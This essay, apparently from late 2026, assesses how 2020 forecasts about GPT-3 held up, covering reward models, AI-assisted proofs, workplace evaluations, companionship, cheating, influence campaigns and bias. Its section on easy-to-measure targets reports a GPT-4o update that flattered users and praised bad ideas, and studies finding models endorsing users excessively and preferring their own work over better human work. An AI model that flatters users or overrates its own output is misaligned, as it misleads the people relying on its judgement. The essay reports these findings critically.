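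1. There can be no mathematical model of how people behave in dialogue.
2. So no computer program can implement such a model.
3. Anything with general intelligence must be able to hold a human dialogue.
4. So there can be no artificial general intelligence.

Landgrebe and Smith give three reasons for the first step: dialogues don't meet the conditions of any known type of mathematical model, people talk in such varied ways that no training set could be large enough, and the words alone leave out much of what a listener has to work out. In their example, something Mary says in the seventh round of a conversation reminds Jack of the third round, and then of a memory that she knows nothing about. His reply makes perfect sense to him but surprises her. Many standard models of processes in time assume that the next step depends only on the present state, and Jack's reply violates that assumption.

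That assumption doesn't apply to GPT-3, which calculated each token from everything in its 2,048-token window. In the seventh round of a short conversation, it could still use the third. Jack's memory was not in the text, but a machine in his place only has to say something that a person might say, and there are usually many such replies. It doesn't have to predict what Jack would have said, which Mary can't do either. Landgrebe and Smith conflate these two tasks when they treat a machine's utterance as a prediction of the next move in the dialogue.

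They also ruled out reinforcement learning. A Go program can calculate its own score, so it can play millions of games and learn from the results. In conversation, they wrote, there is "no winning" that a machine could score automatically and consistently. OpenAI found a way round this for InstructGPT in 2022. It trained a second network to give each reply a score that fitted the paid workers' rankings, using this formula:

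chance that a worker prefers A to B = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(score of B − score of A))

If reply A scores 2 and reply B scores 0.5, the formula gives about an 82% chance that workers prefer A. If they prefer A less often than that, training moves the two scores closer together. The second network can then score replies that no worker has seen, and the language model learns from those scores. The scores measure what workers like, which isn't quite the same as good conversation, but they provide the automatic scoring that Landgrebe and Smith thought was impossible for dialogue.

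They used GPT-2 as evidence too, noting that it answered only 4.1% of factual questions correctly. Six months later, Brown and colleagues reported that GPT-3 answered 14.6% of the same questions correctly with no examples in the prompt and 29.9% with several.

Landgrebe and Smith expected most people to sense quickly that something was wrong with a machine's conversation. In the San Diego Turing tests, most interrogators didn't, even after fifteen minutes. But Landgrebe and Smith's full standard is much stricter than a text chat. It requires spoken conversations of any length, in which the machine can see the other speaker and does more than react, and the person never has to make allowances for it. The San Diego tests covered none of this. The 2019 paper is also more cautious than its title, saying at one point that human dialogue is out of reach "given our current mathematics".

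Landgrebe and Smith (2023), in *Why machines do not understand*, wrote that machines can at best partially emulate the mind, as a weather forecast partially emulates the weather. This comparison rather helps their opponents, because forecasts have improved for decades without becoming complete, and people use them to plan harvests and flights. A partial emulation of the mind may likewise be enough to pass a Turing test or do a job.

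### Bets, brains and benchmarks

In October 2026, Landgrebe and Smith restated their case in terms of ergodicity in *Why machines will still not rule the world* (Landgrebe and Smith 2026). A process is ergodic if what happens to one case over a long time matches the average over all cases. They borrow from Ole Peters an example of a bet that isn't ergodic, so a player who knew only the average would badly misjudge her own future. Each round multiplies her money by 1.5 or by 0.6, with equal chances. The average over many players grows by 5% a round, since (1.5 + 0.6) ÷ 2 = 1.05. But a player who wins once and loses once is left with 1.5 × 0.6 = 0.9 of her money. After 100 rounds with equal numbers of wins and losses, £100 has shrunk to 52p, while the expected average is about £13,150 because of a few extremely lucky players.

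Landgrebe and Smith argue that people and their surroundings are non-ergodic, so the situations in which a model is used never come from the same distribution as its training data. Good results on past data therefore guarantee nothing about the future. This warning is sound, but it doesn't rule out success. Humans also learn from a limited past in a changing world. Landgrebe and Smith say that the brain responds adequately to such situations without preparation, and they call this intelligence. Since the brain does this without anyone having written down an adequate model of the world, they need to explain why a trained network couldn't. The mathematics of non-ergodic processes doesn't explain this, because it applies to brains and networks alike.

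Landgrebe and Smith do answer one popular objection well. The objection is that brains are physical and computers can simulate any physical system, so a computer could do whatever a brain does. They reply, correctly, that nobody could obtain the equations and starting state for some 10²⁶ interacting particles, although developers of language models aren't trying to simulate a brain particle by particle.

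Landgrebe and Smith are also persuasive about benchmarks. In February 2026 OpenAI stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified, a widely used programming test. Its staff had audited 138 problems that a strong model kept failing and found serious flaws in 59.4% of them. Several companies' models could also reproduce some of the official solutions, which suggests that the solutions were in their training data. Landgrebe and Smith admit that flawed tests don't prove their thesis, but they predict that on new, well-guarded tests machines will be unable to cope with "token sequences that are absent from their training material".

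### New results in mathematics

Open problems in mathematics make good tests of that prediction, since nobody can have put the solutions into the training data. OpenAI (2026) announced on 20 May that one of its models had disproved a 1946 conjecture by Paul Erdős. Erdős thought that the largest possible number of pairs exactly one unit apart among n points in a plane grows only barely faster than n. The exact result, given in the blog Computational Complexity (2026), is that for some fixed ε greater than zero, there are arbitrarily large sets of n points with at least n^(1+ε) such pairs. As an illustration, if ε were 0.1, such a set of a million points would have about four million pairs. One researcher ran the model and two others checked the proof.

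The result also bears on Askell's question. According to Scientific American's *OpenAI announces AI’s biggest math breakthrough yet*, the model used known tools, though their use on this problem appears to be new. Sébastien Bubeck, who leads this work at OpenAI, said that the model "did not invent something fundamentally new". Several experts said that a proof that Erdős was right would have been richer, because such proofs usually need new insights. So the model may well have only combined existing ideas, but that was enough to settle a question that had been open for nearly 80 years.

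By July, a counterexample had disproved a second conjecture, the Jacobian conjecture. It says that a map made of polynomials can always be reversed by another such map if it passes a simple test at every point. Anthropic's model Fable helped find the counterexample, which is in three dimensions. The mathematician Terence Tao noted that it is extremely quick to check but that a brute-force search would have been highly unlikely to find it.

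The Riemann hypothesis, proposed in 1859, is about how evenly the prime numbers are spread. For example, there are about 37.6 billion primes below a trillion, and the hypothesis guarantees that the standard estimate of that number is off by at most about 1.1 million. Quanta Magazine's *AI Proved the Quasi-Riemann Hypothesis. What Happens Now?* (2026) reported in October that AI had proved a weaker version and that human experts had worked through the proof. On 20 November, Levent Alpöge of Anthropic released a proof of the full hypothesis. He had found the proof with Claude.

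The proof consists of 17 million lines in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) explains how volunteers confirmed it within a day. Dozens of people compiled the code. The volunteers then used two tools to make sure that it proves the Riemann hypothesis and not a similar-looking statement, and ran the exported proof through several independent checkers.

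Alpöge himself contributed substantially to the proof. *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (MoveTheNeedle.news, 2026) describes how he started in an easier setting and then moved the search to one that might let him combine two ideas. By his account, Claude made an essential suggestion towards the end. There is no readable version yet, and Romero's *AI Just Cracked the Hardest Problem in Mathematics. It Will Change Everything* (2026) reports that Alpöge's attempt to produce one ran past 250,000 pages. Mathematicians have only begun to discuss what the proof means. According to *Jack Thorne on the proof of the Riemann hypothesis* (Plus Maths, 2026), hundreds of them crowded into a Cambridge lecture theatre for a talk on it on 1 December. Until someone extracts the main ideas, nobody can say whether they are new or a recombination of old ones.

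If the prediction about absent token sequences means what it appears to mean, these results refute it. Landgrebe and Smith could fairly reply that mathematics, unlike the open world, has fixed rules and automatic checks, and they set Go aside for a similar reason in 2019. But their impossibility claim is then compatible with machines solving problems that mathematicians had failed to solve for over a century, which most readers would not expect from their titles.

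### Ordinary professional work

Programming results are harder to check than mathematical ones, because running the code tests only part of what an employer wants. Models now often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. Landgrebe and Smith blame AI-written code for outages and high maintenance costs, but in a footnote they call language models "very effective and efficient" for this work if people carefully review the output.

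Models' abilities are also uneven across fields. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* reports scores on indexes that the research group Epoch AI compiles from many benchmarks. GPT-6 Astra set a record of 170 on the mathematics index but scored 164 on the software engineering index, where Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 scored 167.

Epoch has also tried to hand its own work over to AI. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) gives several reasons why benchmark scores overstate how useful models are. Designers often write questions to measure progress over earlier models rather than to compare models with people. They prefer tasks that are easy to grade, and developers sometimes train a model for the test. Epoch therefore chose tasks that its staff do regularly, such as graphic design and planning research projects, and held the models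 to the standards it expects of people. In October the leading models, Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, averaged 65%.

Hong (2026) published *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* on 17 November, three days before Alpöge released his proof. None of the six models tested met the standard for an employee on any task, but two Claude models matched a contractor at analysing a data centre. Fable 5.2 averaged 82% and GPT-6.2 Astra 65%, although the two are roughly level on Epoch's general index. On research tasks, the models reused existing ideas, relied on their first attempts and had trouble picking out the key findings. They also preferred their own output to better work by people, which is a serious problem when they have to decide whether a job is finished.

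The tasks are a narrow sample from one small research group, and a model that earns 82% of the marks has not necessarily done 82% of the job, since the missing part may be what makes the work usable. Even so, this is the best evidence here against the view that general intelligence has arrived. It comes from the same month as the Riemann proof, so neither result alone gives a fair picture of what the models can do.

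### One engine, many agents

In 2020 Chalmers thought GPT-3 didn't look much like an agent, because it seemed to have no goals beyond completing text. He suggested it might be "an engine that can be used under the hood to drive many agents". In that case, people should ask whether those larger systems, rather than GPT-3, have agency or consciousness.

Developers now build agents in very much this way. A typical agent is an ordinary program wrapped around a language model, and it works in a loop:

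1. The program sends the model a goal, a list of tools it may use and a record of what has happened so far.
2. The model writes text that names a tool and what to do with it, such as opening a file or searching the web.
3. The program runs the tool and adds the result to the record.
4. The program sends the longer record back to the model, and repeats this until the model writes that the task is finished.

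In an agent, the model still produces one token after another, as GPT-3 did, and a program turns some of that text into actions. Jozefiak (2026), in *I Am an Anthropic Guy. GPT-6 Astra Made Me Resubscribe to Codex*, describes a personal agent that works while he sleeps. Fable directs it, and smaller models do most of the work. He also tried the agent with GPT-6 Astra. If someone can replace the model and keep the agent, the two are distinct, as Chalmers suggested.

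His image also fits today's models less well in another way. An engine has no preference about where the car goes, but developers now train models to pursue tasks over many steps and to keep a certain character. Some of an agent's behavior therefore comes from the model itself, whichever program surrounds it. Chalmers described GPT-3 correctly, but its successors are closer to being agents themselves.

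Chalmers was inclined to credit GPT-3 with a weak form of intelligence, at least if behaviour is the measure, but not with agency, whereas Floridi credits ChatGPT with agency but not with intelligence. Part of this difference is due to the models themselves, since reinforcement learning was introduced between GPT-3 and ChatGPT. The rest is a disagreement about whether solving problems across many domains is a form of intelligence or only a substitute for it.

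### What counts as human-level

Chalmers's forecast that human-level AGI was probably decades away is the hardest to assess. "Decades" means at least two, so the forecast runs to at least 2040, and "probably" allows for an earlier arrival. Whether it has already failed depends on what a machine must do to count as human-level AGI.

| Meaning of "human-level" | Position in late 2026 | "Decades away" |
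|---|---|---|
| Attempts most kinds of written task without special training | Models do this, and GPT-3 partly did | Wrong |
| Matches leading specialists in some demanding field | Models have helped to settle famous problems in mathematics | Wrong |
| Does a professional's work to an employer's standard | None of six models did so on Epoch's tasks | Could still be right |
| Understands in Floridi's sense | No performance would show it | Behaviour can't settle it |

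Chalmers can't have had the first meaning in mind, because he thought GPT-3 already showed hints of generality. The third meaning is closest to the usual idea of a machine that could replace a person in every kind of task. On that reading, his forecast hasn't been proved wrong yet, but it looks too slow. Anthropic's best score on Epoch's tasks rose from 65% to 82% between two reports published three weeks apart. The remaining 18% may be by far the hardest, but it would be surprising if it took until 2040.

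Floridi and Chiriatti's remark about science fiction can also be read in two ways. If they meant that GPT-3's approach would not lead to more general systems, they were wrong, since the broadly capable models of 2026 grew out of the same basic method. They may instead have meant that none of these systems is truly intelligent, a claim that no result in mathematics or office work could refute.

People who use the models every day have started to qualify the term "AGI" instead of arguing over whether it applies. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka*, quotes Ethan Mollick, who calls the model "almost" AGI, or "jagged AGI", meaning that it is far better at some things than at others. Chalmers expected something like this in 2020, when he suspected that GPT-3 and its successors would force people to break up and rebuild their concepts of understanding and intelligence. This forecast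 needs the least adjustment of any he made.

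## Forecasts about people and society

Several of the philosophers writing in 2020 focused more on what people would do with GPT-3 than on what it was. They expected people to grow fond of chatbots, hand in machine-written essays and fill the internet with machine-written opinions. Each forecast assumed that models would become able to do something new, such as hold a friendly conversation or write a passable essay. Models can now do these things, so whether the forecasts were right depends on how people have used them.

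### Affection and rights

In the July 2020 symposium by Zimmermann and colleagues, Henry Shevlin described using GPT-3 to generate a mock interview with the late novelist Terry Pratchett. Within minutes, GPT-3 had produced "Please help me. I'm scared." Shevlin knew he wasn't talking to a mind in any meaningful sense, but still felt he had to say something comforting. He concluded that it was "a matter of when, not if" people would develop lasting affection and sympathy for such programs. He also imagined people pursuing friendships or love affairs with them, and perhaps demanding rights on their behalf.

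Shevlin's forecast about affection could hardly fail, since he did not say when it would happen or to how many people. It had arguably come true already. Replika, a chatbot companion app, had been available since 2017, and by 2020 some users were telling reporters how close they felt to it.

In 2025 the American non-profit Common Sense Media surveyed 1,060 teenagers and found that 72% had tried an AI companion and 52% used one at least a few times a month. About a third found these conversations at least as satisfying as talking to friends. Trying a companion does not imply attachment to it. A 2025 study of ChatGPT by OpenAI and academic economists found that only 1.9% of messages were about relationships and personal reflection, though this was still nearly 50 million of the roughly 2.5 billion messages sent each day. When OpenAI removed its GPT-4o model from ChatGPT that August, enough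 users protested, some mourning it as a friend, that the company restored access for paying customers within days.

People have also begun to demand rights for AIs, though this is harder to measure. Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft's AI division, complained of a "growing chorus" of people who think AIs may be conscious and may deserve protection. In *A warning about 'model welfare'*, Suleyman (2026) objected in particular to Anthropic, which says in Claude's constitution that it isn't sure whether Claude is a moral patient, a being whose interests count for their own sake. In February Anthropic had held a "retirement interview" with an old model, Claude Opus 3, and then set up a blog for it.

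Three weeks after Suleyman's essay, Anthropic banned "sustained and needless abusive or cruel behavior" towards its models, effective 12 November. According to CBS News' *Anthropic bars "abusive or cruel" behavior toward its Claude AI model*, the ban covers only extreme cases in which a user is repeatedly cruel for no discernible purpose. Ordinary frustration, dark fiction and testing are exempt. In a podcast interview covered in TechSpot's *Anthropic wants to protect its AI's feelings*, Suleyman repeated his objection and called protecting model welfare "very dangerous".

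Suleyman's best argument is that Anthropic's reasoning is circular. Claude learns this uncertainty from the constitution, so its own expressions of uncertainty are no evidence that it has moral status. That is correct, but it doesn't show that Claude has no experiences. For that, he relies on the view that consciousness probably requires a living body, and he admits the science isn't settled. His main fear is that a model trained to think it has rights will be very hard to control. This is an objection to how Anthropic trains Claude. It has little force against the ban, because a company could forbid cruelty to its models without training them to think they might suffer.

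Shevlin expected the pressure for rights to come from users who had grown fond of their chatbots. Some of it has, but the protections that Suleyman attacks came from a developer, Anthropic, which justified them by citing its uncertainty about what it had built. Shevlin called the users' feelings "misplaced", so his view in 2020 was closer to Suleyman's than to Anthropic's.

### Essays

Shevlin also warned teachers that students would use GPT-3 to cheat, and that "human plagiarism may soon be the least of your concerns". A commenter on the symposium noted that companies already paid people to write students' essays, and said software could soon produce endless B-grade essays at a price almost any student could afford. It could also answer the reading questions and write the forum posts that online courses relied on. He recommended moving to in-class assignments and video essays, and asked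 how education would change over the next 10 to 20 years.

The price fell to nothing in less than two and a half years, when OpenAI released ChatGPT for free. In a study published in 2024, Peter Scarfe and colleagues at the University of Reading tested the quality by submitting answers written by GPT-4 under the names of invented psychology students, without telling the markers. The markers failed to flag 94% of these answers, and on average gave them higher marks than real students got.

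The number of students who cheat is less clear. In a 2025 survey of 1,041 British undergraduates by the Higher Education Policy Institute, 88% had used AI in some way for assessed work, up from 53% a year earlier. But this includes asking a chatbot to explain an idea, which many universities allow. Only 18% said they had put AI-written text directly into their work, though some who did so may not have admitted it. In surveys of American high schools by Stanford researchers, 60 to 70% of pupils admitted to some recent cheating both before and after ChatGPT appeared. These figures only run to 2023, but they suggest that AI at first partly replaced older ways of cheating.

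The commenter's advice has caught on. *The Wall Street Journal* reported in 2025 that sales of the blue booklets American students use for handwritten exams had risen 80% in two years at the University of California, Berkeley.

### Cheap text and its readers

Floridi and Chiriatti called GPT-3 the biggest change to writing since the word processor. They expected text to cost almost nothing to produce, "like plastic objects", and "semantic garbage" to spread immensely as a result, from cheap novels to articles in predatory journals, which publish almost anything for a fee. They also expected more clickbait and more misleading text tailored to each reader, which would polarise opinion further.

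In 2025, the marketing firm Graphite estimated how many web articles were machine-written by running detection software on 65,000 English-language articles published since 2020. By late 2024, about half of new articles were mostly machine-written, and the share then levelled off. In a separate sample of articles that ranked in Google's search results, however, people had written 86%. So Floridi and Chiriatti were right about the volume of machine-written text, but much of it seems to have few readers. Detection software makes mistakes, and neither sample covered social media, where the share could be different.

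Floridi and Chiriatti's worry that all this text would strain the world's storage was misplaced. After filtering, OpenAI's main collection of web text for GPT-3 would fit on a laptop.

Luciano Floridi and Massimo Chiriatti predicted that people who write for a living would have less work and would need a new skill, "prompt & collate", which means writing good prompts and combining the best results. They were thinking of an article in *The Guardian*, whose editors asked GPT-3 for eight essays and assembled one from the best parts. Prompting did become a skill, but collating matters less now that one attempt usually produces a usable draft. Floridi and Chiriatti did not mention checking the output, which has turned out to matter more than collating. In 2023 a New York judge fined two lawyers and their firm $5,000 after they filed a brief citing cases that ChatGPT had invented.

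Such errors are easy to miss because the wrong detail resembles the right one, an effect psychologists have known about since 1981. When asked how many animals of each kind Moses took on the Ark, most people answer "two", although they know that the story is about Noah. GPT-3 made this sort of mistake when it gave the wrong birthplace for John Prescott.

Floridi and Chiriatti thought readers would probably not notice whether a person or a machine had written a text, "or even mind". Brian Porter and Edouard Machery tested both claims with poetry in 2024. People shown poems by famous poets and by ChatGPT told them apart correctly 46.6% of the time, slightly worse than guessing. But readers did mind, and rated a poem lower when the researchers told them a machine had written it. They may mind much less about an instruction manual, one of Floridi and Chiriatti's own examples.

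### Online opinion and its echoes

Regina Rini expected GPT-3's descendants to "swarm our digital discourse" until nobody could tell human posts from machine ones. She argued that they wouldn't need to pass an unrestricted Turing test first, because most exchanges online are "brief, task-specific, transactional". Her argument was good, and models that pass for people in fifteen-minute conversations are more than capable of such exchanges.

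Rini put the change "decades? years?" away, a timescale so vague that it could hardly prove wrong. Her claim that people would "simply have come to accept" the mixture is riskier, and so far it looks mistaken. Many people now look for the work of bots, and sometimes see it where it isn't. In October 2026 viral posts claimed that strikes on the data centres of Yandex, a Russian technology company, had silenced Russian bots. The claims involved the German party AfD, Reform UK and Donald Trump's MAGA movement. Graphika's *Yandex Strikes, Russian Bots and Influence Operations* found no notable decline in activity. People who wrongly believe that their opponents are mostly bots have a reason to stop listening to the real people who disagree with them.

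Rini also predicted that bots would echo people's opinions, that the next bots would be trained on those echoes, and that public debate would turn into "endlessly recursive semantic cannibalism". In 2024 Ilia Shumailov and colleagues showed in *Nature* how training models on earlier models' output can damage them. If 1% of texts express some unusual opinion, and the next model learns from 100 texts that the last one produced, the chance that none of them contains the opinion is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%. Rare views therefore disappear first, and once they are gone, no later model can bring them back. Other researchers found that the damage is much smaller if developers keep the old human text and add machine text to it, which is closer to what happens in practice.

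Rini didn't mention that someone might feed the loop deliberately. *The next election influence campaign will target your AI chatbot* (Johnson, 2026) describes a network of fake local news sites across 14 American states that publish articles about political races. Researchers think the network's creators want chatbots to pick up the articles and favour certain candidates. If this works, voters could absorb the opinions in these articles from a chatbot without visiting the sites.

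### Bots in political debate

Justin Khoo took for granted that "armies of troll bots" could overwhelm online discussion, and argued that the law should restrict them. His grounds were unusual, because he appealed to free speech itself:

1. Free speech deserves protection because open discussion is the best way for people to find the truth together.
2. Open discussion works only if people can hear sincere statements and engage with them seriously.
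3. Mobs of bots that spread misinformation or derail conversations prevent this.
4. So the reason for protecting free speech is also a reason for regulating bots.

Khoo concluded that governments may restrict bots, despite the possible objection that this silences the people who run them. He compared a bot to its user's megaphone and granted that restricting it is like restricting what people spend on political advertising. He thought governments may restrict that spending too, contrary to the US Supreme Court's *Citizens United* decision.

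Khoo contributed the justification, but the fear and the remedy both predated 2020. Since July 2019, California had banned using undisclosed bots to deceive people in order to sell them something or influence their vote.

OpenAI's *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations* (October 2026) provides the most detailed recent evidence on the threat. It describes two campaigns whose accounts OpenAI had closed. Johnson's *OpenAI says Iran, Russia used AI journalists, think tanks* (2026) and Antoniuk's *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT* (2026) report the main findings.

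| | Russian campaign | Iranian campaign |
|---|---|---|
| Front | A research centre in Latin America with an invented leader, "Mia Clark" | Seven invented journalists |
| Uses of ChatGPT | Fake leaked documents and scripts for fake audio | Polishing articles, pitching them to editors, writing batches of comments |
| What spread | Some claims drew fact-checks and official denials | Nearly 100 articles in about a dozen outlets |
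| What didn't | Not stated | The social media comments, which got few likes, views or replies |
| OpenAI's impact rating, from 1 to 6 | 5 | 4 |

Most earlier campaigns had rated only 1 or 2. During protests in Bolivia in May, the Russian group released a fake recording of a water company employee saying that the government was about to cut off La Paz's supply, and the government had to deny it. According to Huo (2026), in *OpenAI caught Russians and Iranians using ChatGPT for influence campaigns*, the operatives also used ChatGPT to write updates for their bosses, and these updates helped reveal who was behind campaigns that nobody had previously attributed to Russia.

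The Iranian comments most resembled Khoo's army of bots, and hardly anyone noticed them. The Russian campaign did better with a more traditional method. Local employees wrote most of the centre's original material, apparently in good faith and without knowing whom they worked for. Even a strict law against bots wouldn't have covered those articles, because people wrote them sincerely. OpenAI thought both operations closely resembled the complex ones of "the pre-AI age", with AI making some of the work easier.

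Effects on opinion are harder to establish. An official denial shows that a rumour spread, but not that anyone changed their vote because of it. DiResta (2026), in *Production, Persuasion, and Power*, accepts that AI can increase the quantity and quality of foreign campaigns, but leaves open whether those campaigns influence public opinion. OpenAI's count would also miss a campaign that runs a downloaded model on its own computers, because OpenAI can see only what people do with its own products.

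Developers have meanwhile written their own rules. Anthropic's *2026 Usage Policy update* (2026) describes state media outlets, propaganda offices and commercial firms that used Claude to run fake accounts and news sites. The company had already prohibited this, but has now gathered the rules into one section on deceptive campaigns, political or commercial. The rules target deception rather than bots, which is the better choice and fits Khoo's argument, since his second step applies equally to a hundred paid trolls and a hundred bots.

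### Bias

Annette Zimmermann called GPT-3 "predictably bad" in one respect, because it reproduced the prejudices in its training text. She cited an OpenAI test in which the words it favoured for men included "fantastic" and "stable", while those for women included "bubbly" and "naughty". She acknowledged that the problem was familiar. Google Translate, for example, had until shortly before turned "she is a doctor" into Turkish, which has one word for "he" and "she", and back into English as "he is a doctor". Two years later, a philosopher commenting on Daily Nous' *We're Not Ready for the AI on the Horizon* thought that philosophers' early attention to AI had gone mostly to privacy and bias.

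Later models rarely produce such crude lists, but Xuechunzi Bai and colleagues found in 2025 that the associations persist. They tested eight models that had been trained to avoid prejudice and that gave unprejudiced answers when asked directly. When matching people with jobs, the models still tended to suggest candidates with European names as supervisors and those with African, Asian, Hispanic or Arabic names for clerical work.

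Some biases don't follow the historical pattern. The same year, David Rozado gave 22 models pairs of equally qualified CVs, one with a man's name and one with a woman's, and swapped the names between runs. The models chose the woman 56.9% of the time. This preference may come from later training rather than the original text. Zimmermann was right that bias would last, but its direction has become harder to predict than she suggested.

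Her more original claim was that even a perfect model would produce unjust results in an unjust world. Audits that swap names can't test this. A program might treat Julia and James identically but still reject more women because it prefers applicants without career breaks, and women more often stop work to look after children. Zimmermann wanted developers to ask what a tool is for and how it shifts power, as well as how accurate it is. She also warned against using human performance as the standard of fairness, given how people have treated each other. Her forecast that a powerful model "might supercharge inequality" is much weaker, since "might" rules nothing out, and neither of these studies measured inequality in society.

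### Aiming at what is easy to measure

C. Thi Nguyen did not object in principle to machines making art, but he worried about how companies would train them. A network needs a vast number of examples marked as good or bad, and a large institution can easily produce those marks only from something it already counts, such as clicks, upvotes or hours watched. But art also has value that is hard to count, such as letting people see the world from someone else's emotional perspective. Nguyen therefore expected companies to train artistic AI to make whatever keeps people hooked. His examples were Netflix, which chose *House of Cards* on the basis of viewing data, and video games, whose makers had learned from the gambling industry how to increase "time-on-device".

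Complaints about engagement were common by 2020, but Nguyen explained how the problem would reach language models, and something very similar happened in April 2025. OpenAI had updated GPT-4o partly on the basis of users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The new version flattered people and praised bad ideas, and OpenAI withdrew it within days. The company concluded that the ratings had weakened another training signal that had kept flattery in check. Nguyen had expected the damage to come from the choice of training examples, not from feedback on the model's own replies, but the mistake was the same, because a thumbs-up is easy to collect but only shows that a user liked an answer, which may have little to do with whether the answer did them any good.

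Later in 2025, Myra Cheng and colleagues measured that difference and found that 11 leading models endorsed users' behaviour about 50% more often than people did. In experiments, participants who discussed a personal conflict with a flattering model became more certain that they were right and less willing to resolve it. They also rated the flattering answers as better, so training a model on their ratings would make it more flattering.

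The poetry study gives some support to Nguyen's fear about art. Porter and Machery suggest that readers liked ChatGPT's poems partly because they were easier to understand than Sylvia Plath's or T. S. Eliot's. A company that trained a model on those readers' ratings would push it further towards easy poems.

However, measurable targets don't always lead to shallow work. A formal proof that passes a computer's checks is correct, and models have done some of their deepest work in mathematics. But a high rating for a poem or for advice about a quarrel is at best a rough sign of quality, and it becomes less reliable the harder a developer trains a model to earn high ratings.

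## How reliable the predictions were

Nguyen correctly predicted that companies would train models on whatever was easy to count, but Chalmers expected a slump in excitement that never came. Two predictions are too few to judge the 2020 authors as a group, so sixteen of their claims follow, each with a verdict as of December 2026. Landgrebe and Smith are not included because they wrote before GPT-3 existed, nor is Hofstadter, because he wrote two years after it appeared.

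| Author and field | Kind of claim | What would count as true | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chalmers, philosophy | Forecast | Engineers extend language models to perception and action | Borne out |
| Chalmers, philosophy | Forecast | Excitement about GPT-3 gives way to general disillusionment | Failed |
| Chalmers, philosophy | Forecast | No human-level AGI arrives before about 2040 | Open |
| Vallor, philosophy | Forecast | The next, stronger model fails in the ways GPT-3 did | Failed |
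| Montemayor, philosophy | Forecast | Biased, risky and odd outputs all persist until designers build in attention | Failed |
| Shevlin, philosophy | Forecast | People form lasting attachments to chatbots | Borne out |
| Rini, philosophy | Forecast | People can't tell bots from humans online, and accept it | Open |
| Nguyen, philosophy | Forecast | Companies aim models at what they can easily measure | Borne out |
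| Zimmermann, philosophy | Forecast | A powerful model "might" supercharge inequality | Not testable |
| Khoo, philosophy | Conceptual | Bots have no communicative intentions | Not testable |
| Floridi, philosophy, and Chiriatti, technology | Forecast | Machine-written text spreads immensely | Borne out |
| Floridi and Chiriatti | Conceptual | GPT-3 has no intelligence, however good its output | Not testable |
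| Bender and Koller, linguistics | In-principle | Text alone is too little for a model to learn meaning from | Open |
| Bender and Koller | In-principle | No text-only model can work out three plus five | Failed |
| Marcus, psychology, and Davis, computer science | Performance | GPT-3's common sense is unreliable | Borne out |
| Marcus and Davis | About the mechanism | GPT-3 learned correlations between words and nothing more | Failed |

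A model's behaviour alone can't settle whether Khoo or Floridi and Chiriatti were right, because they disagree with their opponents about what communication and intelligence are. Millière and Buckner trace current disputes about language models to deep disagreements of this sort, so more capable models are unlikely to end them. Zimmermann's claim is untestable because it is qualified with the word "might".

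Bender and Koller's claim about meaning remains open because nobody gave GPT-3 the test that could have settled part of it. The verdict on Marcus and Davis's "nothing more" claim is based on evidence from networks other than GPT-3.

| | Borne out | Failed | Open | Not testable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Philosophers | 4 | 3 | 2 | 3 |
| Linguists and cognitive scientists | 1 | 2 | 1 | 0 |

Seven of the philosophers' twelve claims now have a clear answer, and four of those seven (57%) were right. Two of the verdicts could easily change. Montemayor was wrong about odd outputs but right about bias, so a generous reader might count his forecast as correct, which would raise the score to five out of seven (71%). Nguyen was writing about art, but the best evidence for his forecast comes from a chatbot that flattered its users, so a strict reader would leave his claim open, which would lower the score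 to three out of six (50%). With both changes, the score would be four out of six (67%). The other group got one out of three right, but three claims are too few to say that either group did better.

The predictions that philosophers got right were also fairly easy. Chalmers wrote only that coupling language models to other mechanisms "may be possible", and Shevlin gave no number or date. The failed predictions are more informative. Vallor, Montemayor, and Bender and Koller in their appendix each predicted that a kind of machine would keep failing at something because it lacked a necessary ingredient, and all three predictions were wrong. Forecasts about what people and companies would do with the machines were more accurate, apart from Chalmers's prediction of a slump.

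### A small and hand-picked sample

The scores would have been different if other claims had been chosen. In the symposium by Zimmermann and colleagues, Shevlin also thought it likely that very large systems like GPT-3 would soon make deepfake pictures and videos. Less than six months later, OpenAI announced DALL-E, a version of GPT-3 that makes pictures from written descriptions, though convincing video took several years. Including that forecast would improve the philosophers' record, while including Floridi and Chiriatti's guess that readers wouldn't mind machine-written text would worsen it, at least for poetry. Anyone who picks the claims today knows how they turned out and can favour one side without meaning to.

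The authors aren't typical of philosophers either. Ten of the twelve claims come from one symposium, whose editor was looking for people with something to say about AI, and three of those ten come from Chalmers. Even if the seven settled claims were a random sample, four successes would be compatible with a true success rate anywhere from about 18% to 90%. So the table can show what sorts of mistake these authors made without establishing how good philosophers in general are at predicting AI.

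### Almost no odds or dates

A forecaster is well calibrated if the things she calls 70% likely happen about 70% of the time. Checking this requires a good number of forecasts with probabilities and deadlines, and the philosophers who wrote about GPT-3 in 2020 made hardly any. Chalmers came closest with "probably decades away", which contains a rough probability and a rough date.

The Brier score, a common way of marking forecasts, shows why a rough probability isn't enough:

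score = (p − o)²

Here p is the probability the forecaster gave, and o is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower scores are better, and anyone can get 0.25 by always answering 50%. If human-level AGI arrived in 2030 and everyone agreed that it had, Chalmers would have been wrong to expect a wait of decades. His "probably" could mean that he was 60% sure or 90% sure. At 60%, his score would be 0.6² = 0.36, a modest miss. At 90%, it would be 0.81, a bad one.

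A claim that a model cannot do something in principle implies a probability of zero. Such a claim is easy to grade, but whoever makes it cannot revise it gradually, because under Bayes' rule no evidence can raise a probability of zero. Someone who gave a text-only model a 5% chance of learning to add could have moved to 50% as the scores improved, while someone who thought it impossible had to either explain the scores away or give up the argument.

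### Telling Daniel Dennett from a machine

Two philosophers did put a number on a prediction about GPT-3 before they tested it. Schwitzgebel, Schwitzgebel and Strasser (2023), in *Creating a Large Language Model of a Philosopher*, describe how they fine-tuned the model on the works of Daniel Dennett, a philosopher of mind who had given them permission. They then tested whether people could tell its answers from his:

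1. Ask Dennett ten questions on subjects such as consciousness, God and free will, and collect a paragraph-long answer to each.
2. Give the tuned model the same questions, in a prompt laid out like an interview in which Dennett is about to reply.
3. Cut off each of the model's answers at the end of a sentence, once it is about as long as Dennett's.
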